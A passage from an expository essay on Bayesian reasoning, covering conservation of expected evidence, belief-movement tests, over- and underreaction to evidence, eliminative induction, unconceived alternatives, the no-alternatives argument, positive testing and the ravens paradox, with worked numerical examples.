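The theorem also limits how likely a large change can be. Let p be a person's present confidence in a claim, and let q be the probability that it will ever reach x times p. Imagine that she stops collecting evidence the first time it does. With probability q she stops at xp or higher, and otherwise she ends no lower than zero. Her average final confidence is therefore at least q × xp. But by conservation of expected evidence this average is p. So q × xp can't be greater than p, and

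q ≤ 1/x.

A rational person should think there is at most a 50% chance that her confidence in a hypothesis will ever double, and at most a 10% chance that it will ever grow tenfold. If she thinks the hypothesis has a 5% chance of being true, she should think there is at most a 5% chance that she will ever become certain of it.

When a hypothesis is already probable, the limit on rises is loose. The inspector starts at 0.90, and her chance of ever reaching 0.99 could be as high as 0.90/0.99, or about 91%. The limit on falls is much tighter. The same argument applies to her doubt, the probability that the machine is faulty, which has at most a 1/x chance of ever growing x-fold. For her confidence to fall to 0.50, her doubt would have to grow fivefold, from 0.10 to 0.50, and the chance of this is at most 20%. Someone who is 99.99% sure of a claim should think it at most 1% likely that she will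 ever drop to 99%, since this would multiply her doubt by 100.

Repeated swings in confidence are also unlikely. To go from 20% to 30%, confidence must grow by a factor of 1.5, which has at most a two-thirds chance. To go back from 30% to 20%, doubt must grow from 70% to 80%, which has at most a seven-eighths chance. The chance of ten such round trips in a row is below half a percent. So someone who expects to keep switching between the two figures for the next year has inconsistent beliefs, even though neither figure is unreasonable.

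These limits apply to people who have thought through their probabilities, but many of the probabilities people give are not thought through. Someone pressed for the probability that the next American president will be a potato might say one in 10^50, then change it to one in 10^40. If her first answer had been carefully considered, she should have given this revision a chance of at most one in ten billion. But she only meant "extremely unlikely", so she has no reason to stand by the number. A person who finds that an earlier estimate was careless should correct it, however improbable the correction would have seemed by the old numbers.

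### A river with a waterfall

Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, devised a counterexample to the idea that a person who thinks a claim is probably false should expect to become less confident in it. This idea may seem right because people should expect evidence to move them towards the truth on average.

You are in a boat on a river and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile ahead will say so. If there is a waterfall, you think there is a 10% chance it is large enough to kill you and a 90% chance it is small. Your probability of dying is therefore 0.80 × 0.10, or 8%.

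You will probably see no sign, in which case you will be certain that there is a waterfall and your probability of dying will rise to 10%. If you do see the sign, it will fall to zero. The average is 0.80 × 10% + 0.20 × 0%, which is still 8%. So you can be 80% confident that you will soon be more worried about dying, even though you think you will probably survive. The most likely course, with a probability of 72%, is that your probability of dying rises from 8% to 10% and then falls to zero at the waterfall.

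This happens because you will die only if there is a waterfall and it is large, and you will probably learn that there is a waterfall before you learn anything about its size. If you could hear from upstream how large it was, you would probably start to feel safer sooner. The probability of having an accident on the day of a planned car journey follows a similar pattern. It rises slightly as the departure time approaches and nobody cancels the trip, then falls as the driver covers the distance safely.

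The example is consistent with the rule that evidence moves people towards the truth on average. If you are going to survive, you have a 78% chance of seeing no sign, which raises your estimated risk of dying to 10%, and a 22% chance of seeing the sign, which lowers it to zero. The average is 7.8%, slightly below the 8% you started with, even though most survivors at first become less confident that they will survive.

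The river example also shows how little worry a predictable update can add. Going from 8% to 10% multiplies the probability by 1.25. Under the 1/x limit, a rise that large can have at most an 80% chance of happening, which is the chance it has here. Suppose you pass the place where the sign would have been, see nothing, and decide that you now have a 50% chance of dying. Nothing unexpected has happened, so either you are overreacting or your earlier figure of 10% for a large waterfall was too low.

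Together, these results imply that a person can rationally expect to become more confident in a claim that is probably true, and sometimes even in one that is probably false. But she can't rationally expect a rise without allowing for the possibility of a fall large enough to balance it. Whether people actually update this way is an empirical question, which economists can investigate without knowing what evidence each person saw.

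### Comparing movement with uncertainty

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) starts from the idea that someone who keeps changing her mind ought to be learning something. The paper measures *movement* by squaring each change in a person's probability and adding up the squares. It measures her *uncertainty* when her probability is p by p(1 − p), which is largest at 0.50 and zero at 0 and 1. It proves that, for a Bayesian, the expected movement over any period equals the expected reduction in uncertainty.

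The proof follows from conservation of expected evidence. When a probability changes from p to p′, a little algebra shows that

movement − reduction in uncertainty = (2p − 1) × (p − p′).

The person already knows 2p − 1 before the evidence arrives, and p − p′ is zero on average, so the whole difference is zero on average too.

In the machine test, a pass produces movement of only 0.002 and lowers uncertainty from 0.090 to 0.050. A fail produces movement of 0.559 and raises uncertainty to 0.129. Movement and the reduction in uncertainty both average 0.035 when weighted by the chances of passing and failing. An expected result therefore tends to reduce uncertainty by more than the movement it produces, while an unexpected one produces a lot of movement. The two quantities should match only on average over many tests.

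Augenblick and Rabin found that a single series of beliefs can show that someone moves too much, but not that she moves too little. They measure total movement by adding up the squared changes in her belief. If a Bayesian starts at 0.50 and eventually learns the truth, her total movement should average 0.25 and has at most a 5% chance of exceeding 5, so a total above 5 would be strong evidence that someone is not updating as a Bayesian would. A tiny total, however, can easily come from a Bayesian. They describe a politician who will win unless he makes a gaffe before the election. Suppose he has 100 days to go and about a 0.7% chance of a gaffe each day, which gives him an even chance of winning. If he makes no gaffe, a Bayesian observer's confidence rises from 0.50 to 1 in 100 small steps, and her total movement is only about 0.003. She would follow this smooth upward path half the time.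 This makes the reply to Yudkowsky precise, because it means that no single record of steady drift is enough to show that a forecaster updates too slowly.

With many records, the test can detect errors in both directions. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to a study in which researchers asked volunteers to estimate the probabilities of geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014 and encouraged them to update their answers. The data contained 593,218 estimates by 3,408 forecasters about 291 events. On average, movement was 20% greater than the reduction in uncertainty. Forecasters who moved too much in one half of the year tended to do so in the other, especially if they updated often. Random reporting errors could produce extra movement, but Augenblick and Rabin calculated that the errors would have to be implausibly large to explain the excess. The researchers paid forecasters for taking part,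 not for accuracy, so the result may not hold where mistakes have serious consequences.

Augenblick and Rabin found much smaller departures elsewhere. A baseball website's estimates of each team's chance of winning, updated after every play, moved about 7% too little over 11,753 games. Prices on Betfair, a British betting exchange, moved 4.6% too much across more than 286,000 sporting events, but only 1.2% too much once very small trades were removed. By contrast, when Brown and Chan applied the test to a nationally representative survey of expected earnings in *How Much Can I Make?* (2025), movement was more than five times the reduction in uncertainty. Their simulations suggest that measurement error is unlikely to explain all of the excess movement.

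So in these samples, people's beliefs moved too much on average. But that average can hide underreaction, because a forecaster who overreacts to some evidence may underreact to other evidence.

### Weak and strong signals

Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, argue that people tend to overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. People often know that a piece of news favours a hypothesis but have only a rough idea of how strongly, so they tend to treat it as having medium strength.

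Their first experiment used two decks of cards. A green deck contained more of one suit and a purple deck contained more of the other, in mirror-image proportions. A computer chose a deck at random and showed one card from it to the participant, who then estimated the probability that the card came from each deck. If 60% of the green deck and 40% of the purple deck were spades, a spade would favour green by a Bayes factor of 1.5, and the correct probability for green would be 60%. The 500 participants saw evidence of 16 different strengths. The decks had either 337 or 1,665 cards, so that nobody could work out the answer at a glance.

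Almost everyone updated in the right direction, but the amounts were wrong in the predicted way. Participants updated too much when the correct answer was below 60%, treating the weakest evidence as about twice as strong as it was, and too little when the evidence was strong. The same pattern appeared in a second experiment with unequal prior probabilities for the decks. Earlier researchers had mostly found that people update too little, but they had rarely looked at weak evidence. A survey of 21 papers with comparable designs contained no case in which the correct answer was below 60%.

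Findings from card games may not apply well to ordinary life, so Augenblick and colleagues also asked 500 basketball fans to estimate a team's chance of winning at different points in an imaginary professional game. A basket that takes the lead near the end is strong evidence of who will win, unlike one in the first quarter. The fans overreacted to baskets in the first quarter and underreacted to those in the fourth.

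Betting and financial markets showed a similar pattern. Nobody knows the correct probabilities in these markets, so Augenblick and colleagues compared movement with uncertainty, using bets on about 260,000 sporting events and some 20 years of prices for options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. An option's price depends on where traders think the index will be on a particular date, so it can be used to estimate their probabilities. Months before that date, when a day's news reveals little about the final value, the probabilities moved too much. In the last two weeks, when news reveals more, they moved by the right amount or too little. Prices also reflect traders' attitudes to risk, so this evidence is less direct than the experiments, but it comes from people with money at stake.

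Under-reaction to strong evidence could explain some of the drift that Yudkowsky complained about. In a 2023 working version of the paper, Augenblick and colleagues mention a well-known example from the stock market. After a company announces its earnings, its share price tends to keep moving in the same direction, as though investors had not reacted enough at first. A forecaster who under-reacts to a surprise will likewise spend the following weeks catching up, and her drift really will be a fault.

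Expected results are often weak evidence. Christensen calculated that if someone is 90% confident in a hypothesis and 99% confident of a result, the Bayes factor for that result can't be more than about 1.1. The failure of such a prediction is usually much stronger evidence. So people who treat every result as moderately strong evidence will update too much when predictions succeed and too little when they fail.

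We can estimate the size of this error for the lenient test that 90% of faulty machines pass. A pass has a Bayes factor of 1.1 in favour of soundness, and a fail has a Bayes factor of 10 against it. Augenblick and colleagues fitted a curve to the answers in their first experiment, in which

perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76,

and strength is the natural logarithm of the Bayes factor, Good's weight of evidence. On this curve people switch from overreacting to underreacting at a Bayes factor of about 1.8.

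| Result | True Bayes factor | Perceived Bayes factor | Correct confidence | Predicted confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 1.1 for | 1.16 for | 0.908 | 0.913 |
| Fail | 10 against | 5.3 against | 0.474 | 0.631 |

If an inspector followed the curve, her confidence after a pass would rise about one and a half times as much as it should. After a fail, she would still think the machine was probably sound, when the evidence makes it slightly more likely to be faulty than sound. Weighted by the true chances of passing and failing, her average confidence after the test would be 0.907. She could therefore expect to become more confident on average, which the theorem rules out for a Bayesian. The difference is small for one test, but it would add up for someone who tests many machines or keeps checking the same favourite theory.

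The curve in this calculation was fitted to card decks with even priors, but here it is applied to a lopsided test with a high prior, so the figures are only a rough guide. The theory also assumes that people pay attention to the evidence. Augenblick and colleagues note that people may ignore very weak information. An expected result is easy to ignore, so an inspector who expected a pass may not update on it at all, and would then underreact.

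She can guard against both errors by writing down, before the test, how confident she would be after a pass and after a fail. The average of the two figures, weighted by her 98.1% and 1.9% chances of seeing each result, should equal her current confidence of 0.90. If she wrote 0.913 and 0.631, the average would be 0.908, so at least one of the figures would be wrong. If she wrote 0.90 for a pass, the figure for a fail would also have to be 0.90, which would mean she was planning to ignore the result.

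## Which alternatives does an expected result eliminate?

To write down how confident she would be after a pass, the inspector has to consider what else could make the machine pass. If a pass makes soundness more probable, it must make some faults less probable, but not every fault. Bayes' theorem multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by its likelihood divided by P(E), the weighted average of all the likelihoods. A rival therefore loses probability only if its likelihood is below that average. Other rivals keep their probability or gain some, and a rival that made the result more likely than the favoured hypothesis did can gain probability while the favoured hypothesis loses it.

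Suppose the inspector has a new machine and a test that sound machines always pass. She thinks the probability is 0.90 that the machine is sound, 0.08 that it has a loose wire, and 0.02 that it has a cracked bearing. A loose wire would make the machine fail half of its runs at random. A cracked bearing wouldn't affect the result because the test runs the machine slowly. The probability of a pass is therefore 0.90 + 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.96, so one pass raises the probability that the machine is sound to 0.90/0.96, or 0.9375.

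| Passes | Sound | Loose wire | Cracked bearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9000 | 0.0800 | 0.0200 |
| 1 | 0.9375 | 0.0417 | 0.0208 |
| 2 | 0.9574 | 0.0213 | 0.0213 |
| 5 | 0.9756 | 0.0027 | 0.0217 |
| 10 | 0.9782 | 0.0001 | 0.0217 |
| No limit | 0.9783 | 0 | 0.0217 |

After n passes, the probability of soundness is

0.90 / (0.92 + 0.08 × 0.5ⁿ).

As n grows, the last term approaches zero, and her confidence that the machine is sound approaches 0.90/0.92, or about 0.978. More passes can't raise it above this limit, because a machine with a cracked bearing always passes, just as a sound one does. Soundness therefore remains 45 times as probable as a cracked bearing, however many times the machine passes. The passes even make a cracked bearing slightly more probable, because a small share of the probability removed from the loose wire shifts to it.

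The inspector's earlier series of five passes had no such ceiling, because a faulty machine was assumed to have a fresh 50% chance of failing each run, which made every pass equally strong evidence. With the new machine, each pass is weaker evidence than the last, and the Bayes factor falls from 1.67 for the first pass to 1.06 for the sixth. By then, if the machine is faulty, the fault is probably a cracked bearing, so a faulty machine has a 94% chance of passing.

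### Changing the test

After five passes, the inspector could repeat the same test, and a sixth pass would raise her confidence from 0.976 to 0.977. Or she could run the test at high speed. Suppose that at high speed a sound machine always passes, a machine with a loose wire also always passes, and a machine with a cracked bearing passes only one time in ten. A pass would then raise her confidence from 0.976 to 0.995, a gain about 15 times as large.

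The high-speed test would have been worse as the first test. A pass would have raised her confidence from 0.90 to only 0.917, compared with 0.9375 for the slow test, because a loose wire was the more probable fault at that point. The better test is the one that can remove more of the remaining doubt, and after several passes on one test, that is usually a different test.

This explains why scientists value varied evidence. Hawthorne, in *Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, measures how well a test can be expected to separate a hypothesis from a particular rival. He takes the logarithm of the ratio of their likelihoods for each possible result and averages these logarithms, weighting each by how likely the result is if the hypothesis is true. A test scores zero whenever the hypothesis and the rival give every possible result the same probability. With logarithms to base 2, the slow test scores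 1 against a loose wire and 0 against a cracked bearing, while the high-speed test scores 0 and 3.3 respectively.

Varying the slow test, for example by repeating it on a Tuesday or in another room, therefore eliminates nothing unless some rival hypothesis predicts a different result under the new conditions. But the rivals may include the possibility that we are mistaken about the test. Hawthorne points out that hypotheses usually predict observations only with the help of other assumptions, such as how a measuring device works. A hundred passes on the inspector's gauge can't rule out that it is stuck on "pass", but one run with another gauge might.

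### Rivals that fit every past observation

The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented a kind of rival hypothesis that no past observation can eliminate. He called something "grue" if it is examined before a chosen future date, such as the start of 2100, and is green, or if it is not examined before then and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, so it is also grue. "All emeralds are grue" predicted these observations as strongly as "all emeralds are green", but it also predicts that emeralds first examined in 2100 or later will be blue.

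Each past observation had a probability of 1 under both hypotheses, so the observations have raised the probability of both by the same factor. If a geologist began by thinking the green hypothesis a million times as probable as the grue one, she should still think so after examining a million green emeralds. The emeralds have eliminated other hypotheses, such as the one that half of all emeralds are green, which has made both the green and grue hypotheses more probable. A green emerald in 2100 would refute this grue hypothesis, but not a version in which the change comes in 2200.

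Hawthorne accepts that logicians can always construct such rivals. He says scientists reject most of them at once because they look contrived, and that this judgement of plausibility belongs in the prior. He doesn't think such judgements are mere whims, since scientists often defend them with long arguments and thought experiments. But evidence can't replace these judgements, so two people who disagree about how contrived a rival is won't settle it by observing more emeralds.

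Some rivals with this structure are quite plausible. A battery may work perfectly for 500 charges and then fail. Its first 300 successful charges don't distinguish this possibility from the hypothesis that it will last for 2,000. But an engineer can test the two hypotheses without waiting, by opening the battery or by heating another one to age it quickly. The geologist has no similar test for grue, because the grue hypothesis differs from the green one only in what it predicts about emeralds that nobody will examine until 2100.

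### Induction by elimination

*Eliminative induction* means finding the truth by ruling out its competitors. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on inductive logic, if rigorous evidence shows that all the credible alternatives to a hypothesis are very unlikely by comparison, then the hypothesis is very probably true, even if it seemed implausible at first. Sherlock Holmes, the best-known advocate of eliminative induction, made the stronger claim that once you have eliminated the impossible, whatever remains must be true, however improbable. The entry says that this overstates what evidence can usually do.

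The correction matters because evidence rarely makes a rival impossible. Five passes don't contradict the hypothesis that the machine has a loose wire. They only reduce its probability from 0.08 to 0.0027. Hawthorne argues that Bayesian reasoning is nevertheless a form of elimination, and he shows this by writing the odds against a hypothesis as a sum with one term for each rival R:

odds against H = sum of [P(E | R) / P(E | H)] × [P(R) / P(H)].

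After five passes, the term for a loose wire is 1/32 × 0.08/0.90, or 0.0028, and the term for a cracked bearing is 1 × 0.02/0.90, or 0.0222. They add up to 0.025, so the odds are 40 to 1 in favor of soundness, a probability of 40/41, or 0.976. The evidence affects this sum only through the likelihood ratios. H becomes nearly certain only if every term becomes small, so a single rival whose likelihood ratio stays at 1 prevents this unless its prior was tiny.

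Whenever H becomes more probable, not-H becomes less probable. Calling this elimination is informative because not-H is usually a collection of particular hypotheses, and the calculation shows which of them the evidence has weakened. Someone who knows only that the probability of not-H has fallen from 0.10 to 0.024 can't tell whether to repeat the slow test or the fast one.

Hawthorne also proves that testing can be expected to eliminate false rivals if the true hypothesis is on the list. In the simplest case, a false rival implies that some result can't happen, while the true hypothesis gives it at least a small probability δ on each trial. The chance of refuting the rival within m trials is then at least 1 − (1 − δ)^m. If δ is 0.1, this is 90% after 22 trials and 99% after 44. When the rival makes no result impossible, the likelihood ratio still very probably falls towards zero, provided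 the tests continue on average to separate the two hypotheses. The proof doesn't use prior probabilities, so people with different priors can all rely on it. But it applies only to rivals that make different predictions about the tests people actually run. If rivals agree about every possible observation, the ratio of their probabilities never changes, and evidence can at most show that one of them is true, without showing which.

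John Earman, a philosopher of physics, also defended eliminative induction in his 1992 book *Bayes or Bust?*. He thought scientists make progress whenever they rule out a substantial part of the space of possibilities, even if more than one theory survives. In his main example, physicists developed a common framework that covered many possible theories of gravity, including some that nobody had worked out in detail, and used measurements to exclude whole groups of them. This aim is more realistic than reducing the possibilities to one, but it depends on someone being able to describe the space of possibilities.

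### Why it is easier to become probable than nearly certain

Evidence often raises a hypothesis from a tiny probability to a high one. Suppose a lottery draws a six-digit number at random, and a newspaper reports that the number was 482913. The newspaper misprints one result in a thousand. A reader should give 482913 a probability of one in a million before seeing the report and about 0.999 afterwards. The report has a Bayes factor of about a billion, because if another number had won, the newspaper would have had to make a mistake and also happen to print 482913.

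Someone who has read a winning lottery number in a newspaper learns nothing more from a second copy of the same paper, since any misprint will be there too. A different newspaper might help a great deal, unless both got the number from the same agency. If that agency sends out a wrong number once in 10,000 draws, the reader's confidence can't go much above 0.9999, however many newspapers repeat the agency's number.

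The first report eliminated nearly all the ways one of the 999,999 other numbers could have won, because in those cases the paper would have printed a different number. The remaining alternatives were those in which another number won but an error, such as a misprint or a mistake at the agency, led to the same printed number. These were even less probable than the true explanation at the start, but more reports of the same kind can't eliminate them. In the inspector's case, the cracked bearing is an alternative of this kind.

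The same limit applies whether a hypothesis H starts out improbable or probable. If H has prior h, and the rivals that always predict the same results have total prior b, then H's probability can rise no higher than h/(h + b). In the lottery, h is about one in a million and b, for a mistake at the agency that produces this particular number, is about one in ten billion, so H can rise nearly a millionfold before it reaches its ceiling of 0.9999. The inspector starts at 0.90, close to her ceiling of 0.978, and has already used the easy evidence. To get past that ceiling, she needs an observation that soundness predicts and a cracked bearing doesn't, and such observations are often harder to get.

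### Rivals nobody has thought of

The inspector's calculations assume that the only possible faults are a loose wire and a cracked bearing. To make her list complete, she can add a *catch-all hypothesis*, the claim that none of the hypotheses stated so far is true. But it is hard to say how probable a pass would be if the catch-all were true, because an unknown fault, unlike a loose wire, could have almost any effect. Hawthorne agrees that the catch-all rarely has an objective likelihood.

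Not knowing the catch-all's likelihood may not matter much if its prior is small. Suppose the inspector removes the cracked bearing from her list and adds its prior probability of 0.02 to the catch-all. After five passes, the probability of soundness is 0.976 if an unknown fault would always let the machine pass, and 0.997 if the fault would always cause at least one failure. She therefore knows her posterior to within about two percentage points.

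The catch-all, which covers every theory nobody has stated, matters much more when the hypothesis is a fundamental theory. Suppose a physicist gives such a theory a probability of 0.50, a stated rival 0.10 and the catch-all 0.40. Her theory makes predictions that are certain if it is true, and their success eliminates the stated rival. If the unstated theories also predicted these results, her theory's probability rises only to 0.50/0.90, or 0.56. If they predicted something else, its probability could be close to 1. She may be able to show that her theory is a thousand times as probable as any stated rival and still not know whether it is probably true. Hawthorne says that in such cases scientists can usually only compare stated hypotheses in pairs.

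He expects the catch-all to matter less over time. When someone states a new hypothesis, its prior probability moves out of the catch-all, and scientists can test it. Stating a rival doesn't by itself make the original theory more probable, because the probability only moves from one alternative to another. The original theory becomes more probable if evidence then counts against the rival. If nobody thinks of the right alternative, it stays in the catch-all and can't be tested.

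Kyle Stanford, a philosopher of science, argued that earlier scientists repeatedly failed to think of serious alternatives that fitted their evidence as well as the theories they accepted, and that later scientists came to prefer. He inferred that there are probably such *unconceived alternatives* to today's theories too. Magnus (2009), in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation*, presents this as a descendant of the older pessimistic induction, the argument that present theories will probably fail because past ones did. Anjan Chakravartty called Stanford's version a red herring, but Magnus argues that it reveals something important about science.

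Before Einstein, physicists tested Newton's theory of gravity on the Moon, comets and planets, and it usually predicted what they saw. These successes eliminated many worse theories of gravity. But general relativity makes almost the same predictions in nearly all these cases, so the successes could hardly have helped physicists choose between the two theories, even if someone had thought of general relativity in 1800.

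How serious this problem is depends on the subject. Engineers have taken apart thousands of faulty machines and know most of what goes wrong with them, so an inspector can reasonably give an unknown fault a small prior. Theories about the basic structure of matter have no comparable record, and their history gives some reason to leave the catch-all a large share of the probability. Stanford's argument bears on how large that share should be, since the catch-all covers the rivals that nobody has identified.

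### Does failing to find an alternative count as evidence?

If scientists have searched hard for alternatives to a theory and found none, perhaps there are few to find. In *The No Alternatives Argument*, Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) use Bayesian reasoning to show when such a failed search supports the theory. They had in mind fields such as string theory, whose distinctive predictions concern energies far beyond the reach of experiments. They also mention the Higgs mechanism. From the 1980s, particle physicists strongly believed that no other mechanism could account for their data, so they expected to find evidence of it at the Large Hadron Collider, although they had little confidence in any one detailed version.

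The argument links the failed search to the theory through the unknown number of alternatives. Dawid and colleagues assume that a larger number never makes it more likely that the search fails or that the scientists' theory is *empirically adequate*, meaning consistent with all past and future observations. They also assume that the failed search has no other bearing on the theory, that the difficulty of the problem is independent of the number of alternatives, and that the number makes a difference in at least one case. These assumptions imply that the failed search raises the probability that the theory is empirically adequate. The proof compares each possible number of alternatives with every other. In each pair, the smaller number makes both a failed search and an adequate theory at least as likely, so the two tend to go together. The result holds even if there may be infinitely many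 alternatives, as long as this isn't certain.

To see how much support the argument can give, suppose a physicist thinks her theory is equally likely to have no alternatives or many. She gives it a 0.90 chance of being adequate if there are none and a 0.20 chance if there are many, so her prior is 0.55. She also thinks the problem is equally likely to be manageable or very hard. If there are no alternatives, a search for them must fail. If there are many, the search would miss them all 5% of the time if the problem is manageable and 95% of the time if it is very hard.

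A failed search raises the probability that her theory is adequate from 0.55 to 0.67. But it raises the probability that the problem is very hard slightly more, from 0.50 to 0.65. The failed search would have raised the theory's probability to 0.87 if she had known from the start that the problem was manageable, but to only 0.56 if she had known that it was very hard.

Dawid and colleagues acknowledge that failure to find an alternative may support the hypothesis that the problem is too difficult for scientists more than it supports the theory, and that different scientists may reasonably assign different values to the relevant probabilities. Stanford's history strengthens the first concern, because it suggests that good scientists often miss alternatives that exist. Dawid and colleagues suggest looking at the record of similar theories in the same research programme. If those theories have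 repeatedly predicted new results correctly, the programme probably leaves room for few alternatives. They describe this second argument as informal and only a partial justification.

Other philosophers have questioned whether the result is useful. Menon (2018), in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument*, examines whether the argument can do what Dawid wanted. According to Dawid (2021), in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, the objection is that the argument gives significant support only if the priors for the number of alternatives are adjusted implausibly. He replies that the necessary priors are reasonable in a successful research field. Van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.’s no alternatives argument*, objects that the proof won't persuade an empiricist who doesn't already accept that theories can gain support without empirical tests.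 Herzberg (2014), in *A note on "The no alternatives argument"*, examines the assumption that the number of alternatives doesn't depend on how complex the problem is, and proves a more general version of the theorem.

The no-alternatives argument also doesn't lower the probability of rivals that make identical predictions. Dawid and colleagues count theories that predict all the same observations as one theory, including the Copenhagen and de Broglie–Bohm versions of quantum mechanics, so their conclusion concerns empirical adequacy and not truth. They leave it to scientists to decide what else counts as a genuine alternative, and scientists would be unlikely to count grue hypotheses. So the argument can reduce the probability of the catch-all, but only the part that belongs to alternatives a serious search would probably have found.

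### When to test cases that should succeed

An inspector who wants to eliminate rival hypotheses might decide to stop running tests she expects the machine to pass. Psychologists once gave similar advice. In an experiment by Peter Wason, participants had to discover a rule for sets of three numbers, and were told that 2, 4, 6 fitted it. Many guessed a rule such as "numbers increasing by two" and tried more examples of it, such as 6, 8, 10. These all fitted, and the participants became confident. But the actual rule was "increasing numbers". Every example of the participants' rule also fitted the actual one, so none could show that their rule was too narrow. Trying 2, 4, 7 would have shown this.

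Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, call this habit the *positive test strategy*, in which people examine cases where they expect to find a property, or cases already known to have it. They argue that psychologists had confused testing cases one expects to lack the property with testing cases likely to prove one wrong. The two kinds of test happen to be the same in Wason's task, but if the rule had been narrower than the participants' guess, only cases that fit their guess could have revealed the mistake.

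In many real problems, positive tests are more likely than negative tests to reveal a mistake. Suppose 100 people in a population of 10,000 will develop a disease. A doctor predicts which 100 people will become ill, but is right about only 60 of them, so she also misses 40 people who will develop the disease. She has a 40% chance of finding a mistake if she examines someone she expects to become ill, but only about a 0.4% chance (40 in 9,900) if she examines someone she expects to stay healthy.

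The calculation depends on the property being rare and the hypothesis picking out about as many cases as have the property. When the two numbers match exactly, false predictions and missed cases are equally numerous, but the doctor has to look for the missed cases in the much larger group that the hypothesis excludes. If a proportion p of cases have the property, a positive test is (1 − p)/p times as likely as a negative test to reveal an error. Wason's task met the first condition, since only about one in six sets of three numbers is increasing, but not the second, because the hypothesis "increasing by two" covers far fewer sets than the rule "increasing".

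Which cases to check also depends on which mistake would be worse. In Klayman and Ha's example, an employer who worries more about hiring an incompetent person than about overlooking a good one should check the people she judged competent. For a serious infectious disease, it may be more important to check the people who tested negative, since missing a case could be worse than treating someone unnecessarily.

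Klayman and Ha extend the analysis to cases where even the best rule makes some errors, so no single result is conclusive. They measure a test by the expected change in someone's confidence, in either direction. Successes and failures contribute equally to this expected change, as conservation of expected evidence requires. A test is useful when its chance of failure is well above the best rule's error rate. The inspector's slow test met this standard at first. After ten passes, it has almost no chance of failing, so she should expect running it again to change her confidence very little.

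A positive test is useless if rival hypotheses predict the same answer. In studies by Mark Snyder and William Swann, participants testing whether someone was an extrovert often asked what that person would do to liven up a party. Introverts and extroverts give similar answers because both accept the question's premise. Klayman and Ha attribute the problem to the choice of question, not to positive testing itself. Later studies found that people choose more informative questions when they can, but still prefer questions where a "yes" would support their hypothesis.

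A well-chosen expected result can eliminate many rival hypotheses at once. Klayman and Ha describe a task in which a rule depends on one feature of a letter. Each letter is X or T, large or small, black or white, and on the left or right, so there are eight possible rules. Learning that a small black X on the left fits the rule eliminates four of them. If a large black X on the right also fits, only "black" and "X" remain. People often test one rule at a time instead, which Klayman and Ha attribute partly to the effort of remembering which rules they have already excluded.

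A simple change to Wason's task also helped. Ryan Tweney and colleagues told participants that every set of three numbers was either "DAX" or "MED". Participants had to work out that DAX meant increasing numbers and MED meant everything else. They used even fewer negative tests than usual but solved the problem much more often. They treated DAX and MED as two rules and tried examples of each, so a positive test of their guess about MED could show them that their guess about DAX was too narrow.

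## When does a predicted result lower confidence?

A hypothesis can lose probability when its prediction comes true, if the result was more probable under a rival hypothesis. Skillful Reasoning's *Surprising Implications of Bayesianism* gives a simple case. A result has a probability of 0.8 under one hypothesis, H1, and 0.9 under its only rival, and both hypotheses start at 0.5. The result's overall probability is 0.40 + 0.45 = 0.85, so when it occurs, H1 falls to 0.40/0.85, or about 0.47. If the result hadn't occurred, H1 would have risen to 0.10/0.15, or about 0.67, even though this outcome was unlikely under H1.

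A successful prediction can also lower confidence in a hypothesis that is already probable. If H1 had started at a probability of 0.90, its successful prediction would have lowered that probability to 0.889.

A result can't lower the probability of a hypothesis that entails it, because the hypothesis already makes the result certain and no rival can make it more likely. If all ravens are black, any given raven must be black, so every black raven seems to support the claim that all ravens are black.

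### Ravens and white shoes

The French philosopher Jean Nicod held in 1924 that an F that is G favours the law that every F is G, and that an F that is not G counts against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on confirmation describes how Carl Hempel built a theory on this idea. Philosophers now use *Nicod's criterion* to mean that an instance of a generalization supports it.

Hempel noticed that under Nicod's criterion, a white shoe supports the claim that all ravens are black if logically equivalent hypotheses receive the same support. The claim is logically equivalent to "everything that isn't black isn't a raven", which a white shoe supports by being an instance of it.

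Most Bayesians accept this conclusion but argue that the shoe supports the hypothesis only very slightly. Fitelson and Hawthorne set out the usual assumptions in *How Bayesian Confirmation Theory Handles the Paradox of the Ravens*. Someone draws an object at random from everything in the universe and notes its colour and whether it is a raven. Non-black things outnumber ravens. The probability that the object is a raven is the same whether or not all ravens are black, and so is the probability that it is non-black.

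The following table describes a universe of a million objects that fits these assumptions. For simplicity, either all ravens are black or exactly half are.

| Object drawn | Number if all ravens are black | Number if half are | Bayes factor for "all" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black raven | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| Non-black raven | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Non-black, not a raven | 900,000 | 899,950 | 1.00006 |
| Black, not a raven | 99,900 | 99,950 | 0.9995 |

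Seeing a black raven doubles the odds that all ravens are black, while seeing a white shoe hardly changes them. The shoe provides some support because a non-black object drawn at random might have been a white raven. If the observer already knew that the object wasn't a raven, its colour couldn't have refuted the hypothesis. Hempel thought people find it absurd that a white shoe supports the hypothesis because they confuse these two situations.

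Karmon (2026) objects that people see far more white shoes and green apples than ravens, so the tiny amounts of support from these objects may add up. In the table's universe, if all ravens are black, a person drawing objects at random would see about 9,000 non-black objects for every black raven. Together, the non-black objects would multiply the odds by about 1.65, not much less than the raven's factor of 2. Karmon concludes that a non-black object that isn't a raven should provide no support, and that Bayesian considerations alone won't explain why.

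But the person would also see about 999 black objects that aren't ravens, such as black shoes, and each of these counts slightly against the hypothesis. Together they would multiply the odds by about 0.61, which almost cancels the 1.65. So in this example, someone who looked only at non-ravens would learn almost nothing about the colour of ravens, but she would become too confident in the hypothesis if she counted only the non-black objects.

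More basically, the assumptions may be false. Peter Vranas argued that Bayesians had given no good reason to think that the probability of drawing a non-black object is independent of whether all ravens are black. Fitelson and Hawthorne replaced the assumptions with weaker ones that imply only that a black raven is better evidence than a white shoe. Their result can hold even if observing a black raven lowers the probability that all ravens are black.

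### Good's crows

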